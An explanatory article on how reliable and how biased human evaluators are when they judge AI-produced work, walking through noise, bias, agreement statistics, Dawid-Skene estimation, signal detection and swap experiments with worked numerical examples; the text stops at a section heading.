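# How reliable and how biased human evaluators are when they judge AI-assisted evidence

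## Who judges AI-assisted evidence, and what reliability and bias mean

AI-assisted evidence is any output, document or finding that an AI system produced or helped to produce and that a person must judge. An evaluator is the person who judges it, such as a paid rater who scores chatbot answers, a scientist who referees a paper, a programmer who decides whether a change may enter shared code, or a juror. AI developers, journals, guideline writers and courts act on evaluators' verdicts and often treat them as measurements of the work's quality. But different people give different verdicts on the same item, which is low reliability, and whole groups of people err in the same direction, which is bias. These faults have different remedies, so researchers who study human judgement name them separately.

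### Four settings

Chatbot developers pay people to read a question and two candidate answers and pick the better answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two collections of these judgments in *Diverging Preferences*. In one of them, MultiPref, four raters judged each of 10,000 pairs. One question was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift; one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53.

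Such verdicts become training data through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. Raters rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several people ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. The developer then uses the results to build a reward model, a second AI system that can score any output. Training then adjusts the chatbot so that its outputs score higher on the reward model. A rater who favors long answers therefore influences the scores of far more outputs than the ones she ranked. Human verdicts also supply the answer keys for benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found that inconsistency in the human labels of two such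 tests could change the measured performance of both people and ChatGPT, often by statistically significant margins.

Referees, mathematicians and software maintainers decide whether to accept a paper, a proof or a piece of code made with AI into a shared body of work. A referee's acceptance helps get a paper published, and a maintainer's normally puts code into the software that people run. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines how maintainers make this decision. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four active maintainers of three open-source projects and gave them 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) without telling them the source. For each one, the maintainer either accepted the change or requested further work, and gave a reason. METR concluded that maintainers would turn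 down roughly half of the AI changes that had passed SWE-bench's automated tests.

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, and a meta-analysis pools their numbers. Clinical guidance relies heavily on both. The reviewers first set eligibility criteria (which patients, treatment, comparison, outcomes and study designs) and then extract the figures. When an AI tool has done the screening or extraction, a person has to check it. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (Tu, Farina and colleagues, 2026) describes a common extraction error that this person would need to catch, which is mistaking the standard error, a measure of uncertainty about an average, for the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary.

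Mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation can give a trial far too much weight. Suppose a trial has 25 patients in each group and a standard deviation of 1.25 mm. The standard error of each group's average is 1.25/√25, or 0.25 mm. If the tool enters 0.25 as the standard deviation, the trial appears five times as precise as it is. The usual simple method weights each trial by the inverse of its squared standard error, so this trial counts 25 times as heavily as it should. According to Tu and colleagues, the clue to this error is a standard deviation much smaller than those of the other studies.

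In a jury trial, the judge decides whether jurors may see AI-assisted evidence, and the jurors decide how much weight to give it. Steptoe's *AI In The Courtroom* (2026), from a US law firm, describes a hypothetical fraud trial in which the defence offers an AI-produced forensic accounting report to show that the government's theory does not fit the data. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party in US civil litigation who offers such a report usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic, without a hearing on whether the method is reliable. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out, in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), that no US evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

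Auditors do comparable work outside the courtroom when they examine an AI system before or after its release. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages from people in distress. The researchers note that such expert ratings inform training, safety filters and deployment decisions.

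### Reliability, validity, noise and bias

Suppose four evaluators each score the same AI-written report from 0 to 100. Its correct score is 60, because the organiser planted a known set of errors in it. Anna gives it 61, Ben 67, Clara 69 and David 75.

Reliability is the extent to which different evaluators, or one evaluator on different occasions, judge the same item the same way. This panel's reliability is moderate, with 14 points between the lowest and highest of its four scores. Noise is the unwanted scatter in the scores, usually measured by their standard deviation, which is 5 here. Bias is error that leans one way on average. The panel's scores average 68, which gives a bias of +8 and means the panel is too generous.

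The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, built the book *Noise* (2021) around a simple relation between the two, which Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, set out as

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

The individual errors are 1, 7, 9 and 15. Their squares average 89, which equals the bias squared plus the noise squared (8² + 5²). Bias and noise of the same size therefore add equally to the mean squared error, but averaging the scores of several evaluators reduces only the noise. If *n* people judge independently, the expected squared error of their average score is bias² + noise²/*n*. With four people drawn from a pool like this one, it falls from 89 to about 70, and with a hundred, to about 64. Adding more people can't bring it below 64, because they share the same bias.

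Validity is how far a judgement tracks the quality it is meant to measure. If all four evaluators had given 68, the panel would have been perfectly reliable and still wrong. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, gives a realistic example in which raters consistently prefer longer answers although length has nothing to do with correctness. The review also points out that validity depends on the question. A user's satisfaction can be a valid measure of how helpful an answer seemed but not of whether it was true.

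In practice nobody knows that the proper score is 60, so an organisation can see the scatter in its evaluators' scores but not their bias. Checking only whether evaluators agree therefore measures only noise. Kahneman and his co-authors conclude from this that inconsistency implies error somewhere, but consistency does not imply that there is none, and *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* repeats the point for the courts.

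In everyday use, "bias" means a person's psychological leaning, which does not always produce bias in the statistical sense. Wahid and colleagues explain that a leaning produces statistical bias if most evaluators share it, and noise if it differs from one evaluator to the next. Preferences about answer length produce both. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which ratings favoured long answers overall, but in their own data individual raters often disagreed about how much detail they wanted.

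### Three kinds of noise

Give the same four people a second AI-written report, shorter and plainer than the first.

| Evaluator | Report 1 | Report 2 | Own average | Distance from panel average (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 61 | 49 | 55 | −4 |
| Ben | 67 | 43 | 55 | −4 |
| Clara | 69 | 57 | 63 | +4 |
| David | 75 | 51 | 63 | +4 |
| Panel | 68 | 50 | 59 | |

Anna and Ben are stricter than Clara and David. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this difference in general severity "level noise", and here it amounts to 4 points.

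Evaluators also differ in how they respond to particular items, which is called pattern noise. Anna scores 4 points below the panel on average, so her severity alone predicts 64 for the first report and 46 for the second, but she gave 61 and 49. She and Clara scored the short report higher than their general severity predicts, and Ben and David scored it lower. Pattern noise is 3 points here. The squares of severity noise and pattern noise again add up to the square of the total noise: 4² + 3² = 5².

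Suppose Anna scores the first report again a month later, having forgotten it, and gives it 66. The 5-point difference from her first score is occasion noise, which comes from fatigue, mood, time pressure or whatever she read just before. Wahid and colleagues treat occasion noise as part of pattern noise, and a single round of scoring cannot separate it from stable taste. Separating the two requires a test-retest study, in which the same evaluator judges the same item twice.

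Which kind matters depends on the form of the verdict. All four evaluators put the first report above the second, so a pairwise preference would have been unanimous, because severity cancels out when one person compares two things. Sibony similarly observes in *Sounding the alarm on system noise* (McKinsey Quarterly) that relative judgements tend to be less noisy than absolute ones. With a pass mark, severity has its full effect. If the mark is 70, David approves the first report and the other three reject it.

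Software maintainers judge changes against something like a pass mark. METR also gave its four maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 percent, but rated about 85 percent as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable. METR takes this as a sign that the last stretch before acceptance is subjective. That is plausible, but the maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally rely on. Because only one maintainer reviewed each change, the 68 percent reflects a mix of how strict the maintainers are, their individual tastes, and how their judgments vary from one occasion to another.

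### Why evaluators disagree

Sibony defines noise as *unwanted* variability, but some variability is wanted, or at least nobody's fault. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) drew on an older division of the causes of variability into unclear labels, ambiguous texts and differences between workers, while *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) groups them into data, task and annotator factors. Separating mistakes, vague criteria and real differences in values helps most in deciding who is at fault.

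A mistake is getting a checkable fact wrong. For example, a reviewer might overlook that 0.25 is a standard error, or a rater might miss that a chatbot's citation does not exist. Once someone points out the fact, the evaluator should change the verdict.

When criteria are vague, each evaluator answers a slightly different question. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer describes itself as a server and the other prints the server's command prompt, and both are reasonable readings of the instruction. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts both unclear guidelines and lapses of attention as noise. That is a fair description of the data, but fixing vague criteria requires rewriting the question, and replacing the evaluators would not help.

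Raters with different values can disagree even when they have the facts and are answering the same question. For example, when a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one chatbot answer says there are none and another lists some. Raters who disagree about which answer is better may both have understood the answers correctly.

Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as complexity, length or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75 percent of the disagreements in their two datasets. Faults in the answers, such as invented facts, played a part in 14 percent of cases in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. However, they assigned these causes themselves and agreed with one another only moderately. Many of the cases could also be classified in more than one way. For example, raters may disagree over length because their tastes differ, or because nobody told them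 how long an answer the user wanted.

Jafari and colleagues went further towards distinguishing these. Their three psychiatrists had similar training, the same instructions and a calibrated rubric, but still agreed poorly, and they agreed least on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One prioritised safety, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. This looks like a difference in values that better instructions would not remove. However, three people are too few to show how common each outlook is, and someone who describes a coherent approach in an interview may still rate inconsistently.

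Evaluators may also have no view at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, or made one up on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. An apparent clash of values should therefore count as real only if it persists when the same people are asked again.

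Only mistakes are clearly evaluator error. Whether other disagreement counts as error depends on the evaluators' role, which Coyne's distinctions help to clarify. If evaluators extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, any departure from what the developer would have said is wrong. If they supply evidence about a fact, at least one of two people who contradict each other is wrong. If they supply evidence about what the public thinks, their disagreement is itself a finding. And if they act as representatives with some authority to decide how the system should behave, there may be no correct answer. A developer who takes the majority vote in every case has already decided what role the evaluators play, usually without noticing.

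### When a feature is irrelevant

Much of the research on bias changes something about an item that "should not matter" and watches whether the verdicts move. This needs a test for what should not matter. A feature is irrelevant if it carries no information about the quality in question once the evaluator has read the content. Write *Q* for the quality, *C* for the content and *F* for the feature. Then *F* is irrelevant when

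P(*Q* | *C*, *F*) = P(*Q* | *C*),

that is, when learning *F* after reading *C* gives no reason to change one's estimate of *Q*.

Some influences on a judgment are clearly irrelevant. Kahneman mentions that judges' sentences vary with the outside temperature, which has no bearing on what a defendant deserves. The order in which two chatbot answers appear on a screen is likewise irrelevant to their quality. Whether other influences are relevant depends on the quality being judged. A proof's layout affects how readable it is but not whether it is correct, so an evaluator who marks down a proof for poor layout has made an error only if the task was to judge correctness.

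The condition "once the evaluator has read the content" is important and open to dispute. A maintainer with ten minutes for a long change has not absorbed everything in it, and may reasonably use the author's record to guess at the rest. Some of what she needs to know is not in the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a 2026 study of AI-written pull requests, reports that reviewers look for clear intent and concrete validation, and also for identifiable ownership and a responsive human, because someone will have to maintain the code once it is merged. Who wrote a patch may well be irrelevant to whether it works, but it is much harder to argue that authorship is irrelevant to whether the project should take it on. The disagreement over authorship largely depends on which of these questions the evaluator was supposed to answer.

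## Measuring agreement and error

Two evaluators who accept or reject the same 100 AI-written reports will agree on some of them by luck. Even if each accepted half the reports at random, they would give the same verdict about 50 times. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, measures agreement beyond this level:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the share of items on which the evaluators agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts. Raw agreement is 80 percent in both these batches, but kappa is very different.

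| | Balanced batch | Lopsided batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 40 | 75 |
| Both reject | 40 | 5 |
| Only the first evaluator accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second evaluator accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.745 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

In the balanced batch, each evaluator accepts 50 reports. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for acceptances plus 0.5 × 0.5 for rejections, or 0.50, so kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. In the lopsided batch, each evaluator accepts 85. Chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, which leaves little room for agreement above chance, and kappa is 0.055/0.255, or about 0.22.

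The same two people could produce both tables. Suppose each gives the right verdict on 89 percent of sound reports and 89 percent of flawed ones, and their mistakes are independent. The expected result is the balanced table if half the reports are sound and the lopsided table if 95 percent are. Kappa can therefore fall when a developer's chatbot improves and more of its reports are sound, even if the evaluators are as accurate as before.

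The lower kappa is still meaningful, because it reflects how little information a rejection carries in the lopsided batch. Only about five reports in that batch are flawed, yet each evaluator rejects 15, of which only about four are flawed. Kappa also falls when evaluators reject nearly everything, as two committees at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference did when they judged the same papers. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on the kappa paradox, points out that an evaluator who habitually picks one verdict can also lower kappa. A low kappa alone therefore doesn't show whether the items or the evaluators are responsible.

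Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, worked through 14 such tables. In one, the raters agreed on 90 of 100 items, but kappa was slightly negative because they never both rejected the same item. Shankar and Bangdiwala also showed that kappa can be higher when raters differ more in strictness. With raw agreement fixed at 60 percent, kappa was 0.13 when the two raters accepted 60 and 70 items, and 0.26 when they accepted 60 and 30. The larger difference lowers the agreement expected by chance, so the same raw agreement gives a higher kappa.

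Several statistics are meant to avoid these effects, but each introduces effects of its own. PABAK is 2Pₒ − 1, so it gives 0.60 for both batches and hides the difference between them. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised. It gives 0.64 for the balanced batch and 0.76 for the lopsided one, ranking them in the opposite order from kappa. Reporting agreement on acceptances and rejections separately seems more useful. When one evaluator in the lopsided batch accepts a report, the other also accepts it 88 percent of the time, but when one rejects a report, the other also rejects it only 33 percent of the time. In the balanced batch, both figures are 80 percent.

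In practice, percent agreement can be much higher than kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared the verdicts of 21 model graders (AI systems that score outputs in place of a person) with human verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers. The grader with the highest kappa on one benchmark matched the human verdict 85 percent of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. The 85 percent excludes comparisons that people called a tie, so chance agreement may not explain the whole gap.

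### Several evaluators, and scores instead of verdicts

Cohen's kappa compares two evaluators who sort the same items into categories. Chatbot developers often have dozens of raters, each of whom sees a fraction of the items. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, missing ratings, and several kinds of scale. It compares disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

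With alpha, the researcher chooses how much each disagreement counts. On a five-point scale, squaring the differences makes a 1 against a 5 count 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5, whereas basic kappa counts both the same. Alpha is still affected by the prevalence problem, and also comes to 0.22 on the lopsided batch.

When every evaluator gives every item a numerical score, researchers usually prefer the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, start from a model in which each score is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater, and a leftover:

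score = average + item + rater + residual.

The item effect is how good the group thinks the item is, the rater effect is severity, and the residual contains pattern and occasion noise. The ICC for one rater is the share of the total variance that comes from items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance).

For example, Anna, Ben, Clara and David gave two AI-written reports average scores of 68 and 50. The standard formulas give an estimated item variance of 156, rater variance of 9.3 and residual variance of 24, so the ICC is 156/189.3, or 0.82, though two reports are far too few for a real estimate. The panel was 8 points too generous on the first report, but lowering every score by 8 would leave the ICC at 0.82. An ordinary correlation between two raters would also miss any difference in their severity, since it reflects only whether their scores rise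 and fall together.

The ICC also depends on how much the items in the batch differ. If the two reports had averaged only 6 points apart, with the same scatter among the four evaluators, the ICC would have been about 0.26. When researchers pool different tasks, a wide spread of items can make raters look reliable overall even if they are unreliable on some tasks. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six AI models score 150 items from six benchmarks. Both groups looked highly reliable on the pooled items, but agreement among the models fell sharply on subjective, open-ended tasks.

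### What averaging removes

Averaging several people's scores cancels part of their individual noise. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of *k* raters from the reliability *r* of one:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If a single rater's reliability is 0.35, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 1.05/1.70, or about 0.62, for the average of three raters' scores, and 0.84 for the average of ten. An organisation deciding how many raters to hire can use the same formula to find how many it needs for a given reliability. The formula follows from how averaging affects variance. At a reliability of 0.35, differences between items account for 35 parts of the variance in one person's scores and noise for 65. Averaging three people's scores leaves the item variance unchanged and cuts the noise to 65/3, or about 22, so items account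 for 35 parts of 57, or about 0.62.

The variance assigned to "items" includes everything the raters respond to in common. Suppose that of the 35 parts, 25 reflect the quality of the answers and 10 reflect a shared preference for long answers. Averaging preserves both. With three raters the reliability is still 0.62, but quality accounts for only 44 percent of the variance in the averages. As more raters are added, the reliability approaches 1, while the share due to quality approaches only 71 percent. The shared preference raises the measured reliability but makes the scores less valid.

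Researchers can estimate how much shared error reduces the value of a panel if they have trusted answers to compare with. For *n* evaluators whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent evaluators is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

If ρ, the correlation between evaluators' errors, is zero, ten evaluators provide ten independent judgments. If ρ is 0.2, they provide the equivalent of about 3.6, and adding more evaluators of the same kind cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, or five.

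Most measurements so far come from model graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine model graders from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. On one dataset, the nine graders were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas independent graders of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together.

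Kohli also estimated that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This figure is rough because it comes from drawing ten labels at random from each item's pool of human labels. That method treats people as interchangeable, so it can't detect errors that particular people share because they trained together or work for the same firm. It also treats the majority label in each pool as correct, so it doesn't count mistakes that most people make.

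Ignoring shared errors can change the outcome of a comparison. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten model graders vote on pairs of answers and repeatedly drew batches of 100 pairs. On one type of task, the difference was significant in 79 percent of batches when the test counted all 1,000 votes as separate observations, but in only 52 percent when it counted each pair once. A researcher with ten human raters and 100 items can make the same mistake by counting their 1,000 ratings as separate observations.

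Evaluators who make different mistakes add more independent information than similar ones do. In the same study, six leading models had an effective number of 1.9 independent graders, and adding five weaker models doubled this to 3.8. The most accurate panel, however, was a group of three leading models with an effective number of 1.4. The effective number measures only how much information the votes duplicate, so a small group of very accurate evaluators can beat a more varied one.

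### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Organisations often don't have trusted answers to check raters against. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each rater's error rates from the votes alone. The idea is that a rater who often disagrees with the others is probably less accurate, so her votes should count for less.

Suppose Erik, Farah and Grace each accept or reject the same 100 reports, half of them sound. Erik gives the right verdict on 90 percent, and Farah and Grace on 70 percent each. Their mistakes are independent and equally common on sound and flawed reports. The researcher sees only the votes. All three agree on 45 reports, Erik disagrees with the other two on 13, and Farah and Grace each disagree with the other two on 21. The method then goes through a loop. *DAiSEE* (2016), a paper that used the method to label video clips, describes the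 loop in four steps.

1. Guess the true label of each report. The majority vote serves as the first guess.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates from the guesses. Erik disagrees with the majority on 13 reports, so his estimated accuracy is 87 percent. Farah and Grace each disagree on 21, so theirs is 79 percent.
3. Re-estimate the labels, giving more accurate raters more weight. When Erik stands alone, the weight behind his verdict is 0.87/0.13, or 6.7. The weight behind the other two is (0.79/0.21)², or 14.2. The probability that Erik is right is therefore 6.7/(6.7 + 14.2), or 32 percent.
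4. Re-estimate the error rates from these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The probability that Erik is right when the other two disagree with him rises to 41 percent in the next round, passes 50 percent in the seventh, and settles at 62 percent. The estimated accuracies settle at their true values of 90, 70 and 70 percent. Majority voting would have labelled 87 of the reports correctly on average, and Dawid-Skene labels 90 correctly.

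The full method allows different error rates for different true labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the general rule for step 3:

P(true label is *k*, given the votes) ∝ πₖ × P(first vote | *k*) × P(second vote | *k*) × …

Here πₖ is the estimated share of items whose true label is *k*, and ∝ means "in proportion to". This flexibility helps when raters miss one kind of item more often than the other. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated raters who overlooked true matches more often than they reported false ones. With three raters per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 88 percent of the labels and majority voting recovered 79 percent.

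Multiplying the probabilities in this way is correct only if raters' mistakes are independent given the true label. *Snorkel* (2017), a paper on building training data from unreliable sources, lists this assumption and another, that a rater is equally likely to label any item within a class correctly. Human evaluators are likely to violate both, because some flaws are harder to see than others and people with similar tastes miss the same ones.

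Suppose Farah and Grace are both too impressed by a polished layout. Each is still right on 70 of the 100 reports, but both are now wrong on the same 25. Erik is as accurate as before. All three now agree on 61 reports, Erik disagrees with the other two on 29, and Farah and Grace are each the only dissenter on 5. The method estimates from these votes that Farah and Grace are each 95 percent accurate and Erik only 68 percent. When Erik disagrees with the other two, the method gives his verdict less than a 1 percent chance of being right, although he is right 78 percent of the time. The final labels are correct on 74 reports, but the method's probabilities imply that about 97 are correct.

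The researcher could not detect the problem from the votes. Three raters with two possible verdicts can produce eight voting patterns, and the model has seven unknowns, which are the share of sound reports and two error rates for each rater. This leaves 8 − 7 − 1 = 0 degrees of freedom for testing the model's fit, according to the formula in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024).

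A fourth rater makes such a test possible, but the result isn't very informative. Medical statisticians use the same model to estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests. Okkaoglu and colleagues simulated four diagnostic tests, two of which shared errors, in 504 scenarios. A common check for which tests shared errors identified that pair 12 percent of the time and wrongly flagged the two independent tests 65 percent of the time. The model overestimated, by a median of 9 percentage points, the share of true cases that the two correlated tests detected.

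Real votes give mixed results too. On one of Kohli's datasets, Dawid-Skene was right on 70.7 percent of items and majority voting on 72.0 percent. On another, Dawid-Skene did slightly better. Statisticians can add terms for shared errors to the model. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) recommend doing so even when nobody is sure the errors are related, because they found little loss of precision. But someone still has to decide which raters might share errors. Including items with known answers is a more direct remedy. If the researcher had planted 20 flawed reports with polished layouts, Farah's and Grace's weakness would have shown up.

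### False acceptance and false rejection

An organisation can use known-answer items to measure false acceptances, where an evaluator approves flawed work, and false rejections, where an evaluator rejects sound work. Sensitivity is the share of sound items that an evaluator accepts, and specificity is the share of flawed items that an evaluator rejects. Researchers often reverse these definitions when the task is to find flaws. The organisation needs both sound and flawed items to measure both errors. METR's 47 human-written changes, which projects had already merged, could reveal false rejections but not false acceptances.

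A single accuracy figure combines an evaluator's discrimination, or ability to tell sound items from flawed ones, with her strictness. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each item gives the evaluator an impression of its quality, and that sound items tend to give stronger impressions than flawed ones, though the two ranges overlap. She accepts an item when the impression exceeds her threshold. Discrimination is how far apart the two ranges are, and strictness is how high she sets the threshold.

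If impressions of both kinds follow bell curves of equal width, discrimination is

d′ = z(share of sound items accepted) − z(share of flawed items accepted),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A strict evaluator who accepts 80 percent of sound reports and 10 percent of flawed ones has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12. A lenient evaluator who accepts 95 percent of sound reports and 32 percent of flawed ones has almost exactly the same d′. They can tell sound work from flawed equally well, but the lenient evaluator lets through three times as many flawed reports.

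An organisation can often change an evaluator's strictness with an instruction, such as "reject if in doubt", but improving discrimination usually takes more time per item, better tools or more knowledge. Telling the lenient evaluator to be careful will reduce her false acceptances, but she'll also reject more sound work. The right level of strictness therefore depends on which error does more harm. A false acceptance might put a wrong dose into clinical guidance, while a false rejection might waste a day's work.

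When many evaluators share the work, an item's fate can depend on who happens to receive it. Rater-severity models try to remove this luck. The best known is the many-facet Rasch model, which the measurement specialist John Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s from the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For a simple accept-or-reject decision it takes the form

ln(P / (1 − P)) = quality of the item − severity of the evaluator,

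where P is the probability of acceptance. A report with a quality of 1 has an 82 percent chance with a lenient evaluator whose severity is −0.5, but only a 50 percent chance with a strict one whose severity is 1. The model estimates all the qualities and severities together. Further terms can allow for the difficulty of each criterion or for the steps of a rating scale.

To separate an evaluator's severity from the quality of the work, the model needs overlapping assignments. If David judges only one batch and Anna only another, and David accepts more, nobody can tell whether he is lenient or his batch was better. The model measures severity relative to other evaluators, so a panel that is too generous as a whole looks normal. Since it gives each person one level of severity, it can't correct for someone who is harsh only towards short reports.

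### Correcting an observed acceptance rate

False acceptances and false rejections distort any acceptance rate that an organisation reports. If θ is the true share of sound items, the expected observed rate is

observed = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

The first part counts sound items that evaluators accept, and the second counts flawed items that slip through. Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

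θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose evaluators accept 50 percent of a chatbot's reports, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The corrected estimate of the share of sound reports is 0.4/0.7, or about 57 percent. Out of 100 reports, evaluators would accept about 46 of the 57 sound ones and about 4 of the 43 flawed ones, for a total of 50.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the formula to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and show that the direction of the distortion depends on the true rate. With these error rates, the observed rate is too high when fewer than a third of the reports are sound and too low when more than a third are. An organisation that compares uncorrected rates will therefore tend to underestimate the difference between weak and strong systems.

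The correction adds uncertainty. If the organisation measured its error rates on 50 sound and 50 flawed reports, and the acceptance rate on 500 others, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would run from about 45 to 71 percent. If it knew the error rates exactly, the range would be roughly 51 to 63 percent. In this example, adding known-answer reports would therefore narrow the interval more than adding ordinary ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1. When evaluators' sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the formula multiplies any error in the observed rate by five.

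A correction formula cannot recover information that evaluators never provided. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI check on customer-service agents' work that reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. The correction formula gave a defect rate of zero or below.

The assumption that error rates stay constant is harder to check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews, measured an AI classifier's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments and used them to correct the classifier's results on 65,704 pairs. The paper acknowledges that this correction assumes the same error rates throughout.

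For AI-assisted evidence, the assumption can fail in a way that favours one chatbot over another. Suppose two chatbots each produce sound reports half the time, but one writes more fluently, so evaluators catch 90 percent of the plain chatbot's flawed reports and only 70 percent of the fluent one's. If they accept 80 percent of sound reports from both (a sensitivity of 0.8), they accept 45 percent of all the plain chatbot's reports and 55 percent of the fluent one's. If the organisation corrects both figures using the specificity of 0.9 it measured on plain reports, it gets 50 and 64 percent. The correction widens the gap from 10 to 14 percentage points, although the two chatbots produce sound reports equally often. To avoid this, the organisation would have to measure error rates separately for each chatbot, and again after each major update.

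Measuring evaluators' error also requires items whose correct verdict is known. Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth, which is reasonable for measuring how closely a model grader matches people but not for measuring people's own errors. In simulations by Keddie and colleagues, treating an imperfect reference test as perfect made the other tests' specificity look at least 10 percentage points lower than it was. Planting errors in the items avoids this problem, although evaluators may find planted errors easier or harder to catch than the ones AI systems actually make.

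### Swap experiments

An organisation can measure how much an irrelevant feature biases evaluators without knowing any correct verdicts. It changes only that feature of an item and assigns the versions to evaluators at random. Suppose it asks 200 people to score the same report and tells a random half of them that an AI system helped to write it. If that half gives the report 62 on average and the other half gives it 66, the estimated effect of telling them is −4 points.

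Random assignment justifies this conclusion, because strict, tired or hurried evaluators are equally likely to end up in either group. Both groups judge identical content, so the report's true quality cancels out when the researcher subtracts one average from the other. Comparing real reports with and without an AI label would instead mix the effect of the label with any difference in quality.

Chance could account for part of the 4-point difference. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.8 points. Researchers can often reduce this margin by having each person score several different reports, with the label assigned at random to each, so that a person's general severity affects both the labelled and unlabelled scores. However, people who see the label on only some reports may guess the purpose of the study and change their behaviour.

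A difference between the averages measures only the bias from the feature the researcher changed. The panel could be far too generous towards every report and the experiment wouldn't detect it. The average difference can also be zero even when evaluators react to the label. If half of them add 6 points for the label and half subtract 6, the label creates noise instead of bias, and an author's score depends on who reads the report. Researchers can check for this by having each evaluator judge many items and estimating the label's effect on each evaluator.

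The researcher must also make sure that only one feature has changed. Swapping the order of two answers is one of the cleanest ways to do this, because every word stays the same. Norman and colleagues did this with their 21 model graders and measured how far each grader's preference for one position departed from an even split. The departures ranged from 0.2 to 19 percentage points. Two graders with large preferences also gave almost the same verdicts when they judged the same items again, with a test-retest reliability above 0.95. A grader that always chose the first answer would give identical verdicts every time, so repeating the test in the same order would never reveal its bias.

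Changing an answer's layout or shortening it is a less clear test of bias. A table may make an error easier to find, and cutting an answer in half almost always removes information. If ratings then change, evaluators may be responding partly to the content, as they should.

Swap experiments are more informative when they include known-answer items. Suppose an AI label lowers acceptance of sound reports from 80 to 70 percent, and of flawed reports from 10 to 5 percent. d′ is 2.12 without the label and 2.17 with it, so the label makes evaluators stricter, but they tell sound reports from flawed ones about as well as before. If acceptance of flawed reports had stayed at 10 percent, d′ would have fallen to 1.81, meaning that evaluators had become worse at telling them apart. An experiment with only sound reports would show the same 10-point drop in both cases.

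## Whether evaluators agree with each other and with themselves

Organisations rarely have two panels judge the same work independently, because it doubles the effort. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, did it in 2014 and 2021. Both experiments came before chatbots were in wide use, so they show how consistent expert referees are when AI plays little part. Smaller studies have since measured agreement among people who grade AI-written proofs, use AI tools to screen studies or score chatbot answers.

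### Two committees, the same papers

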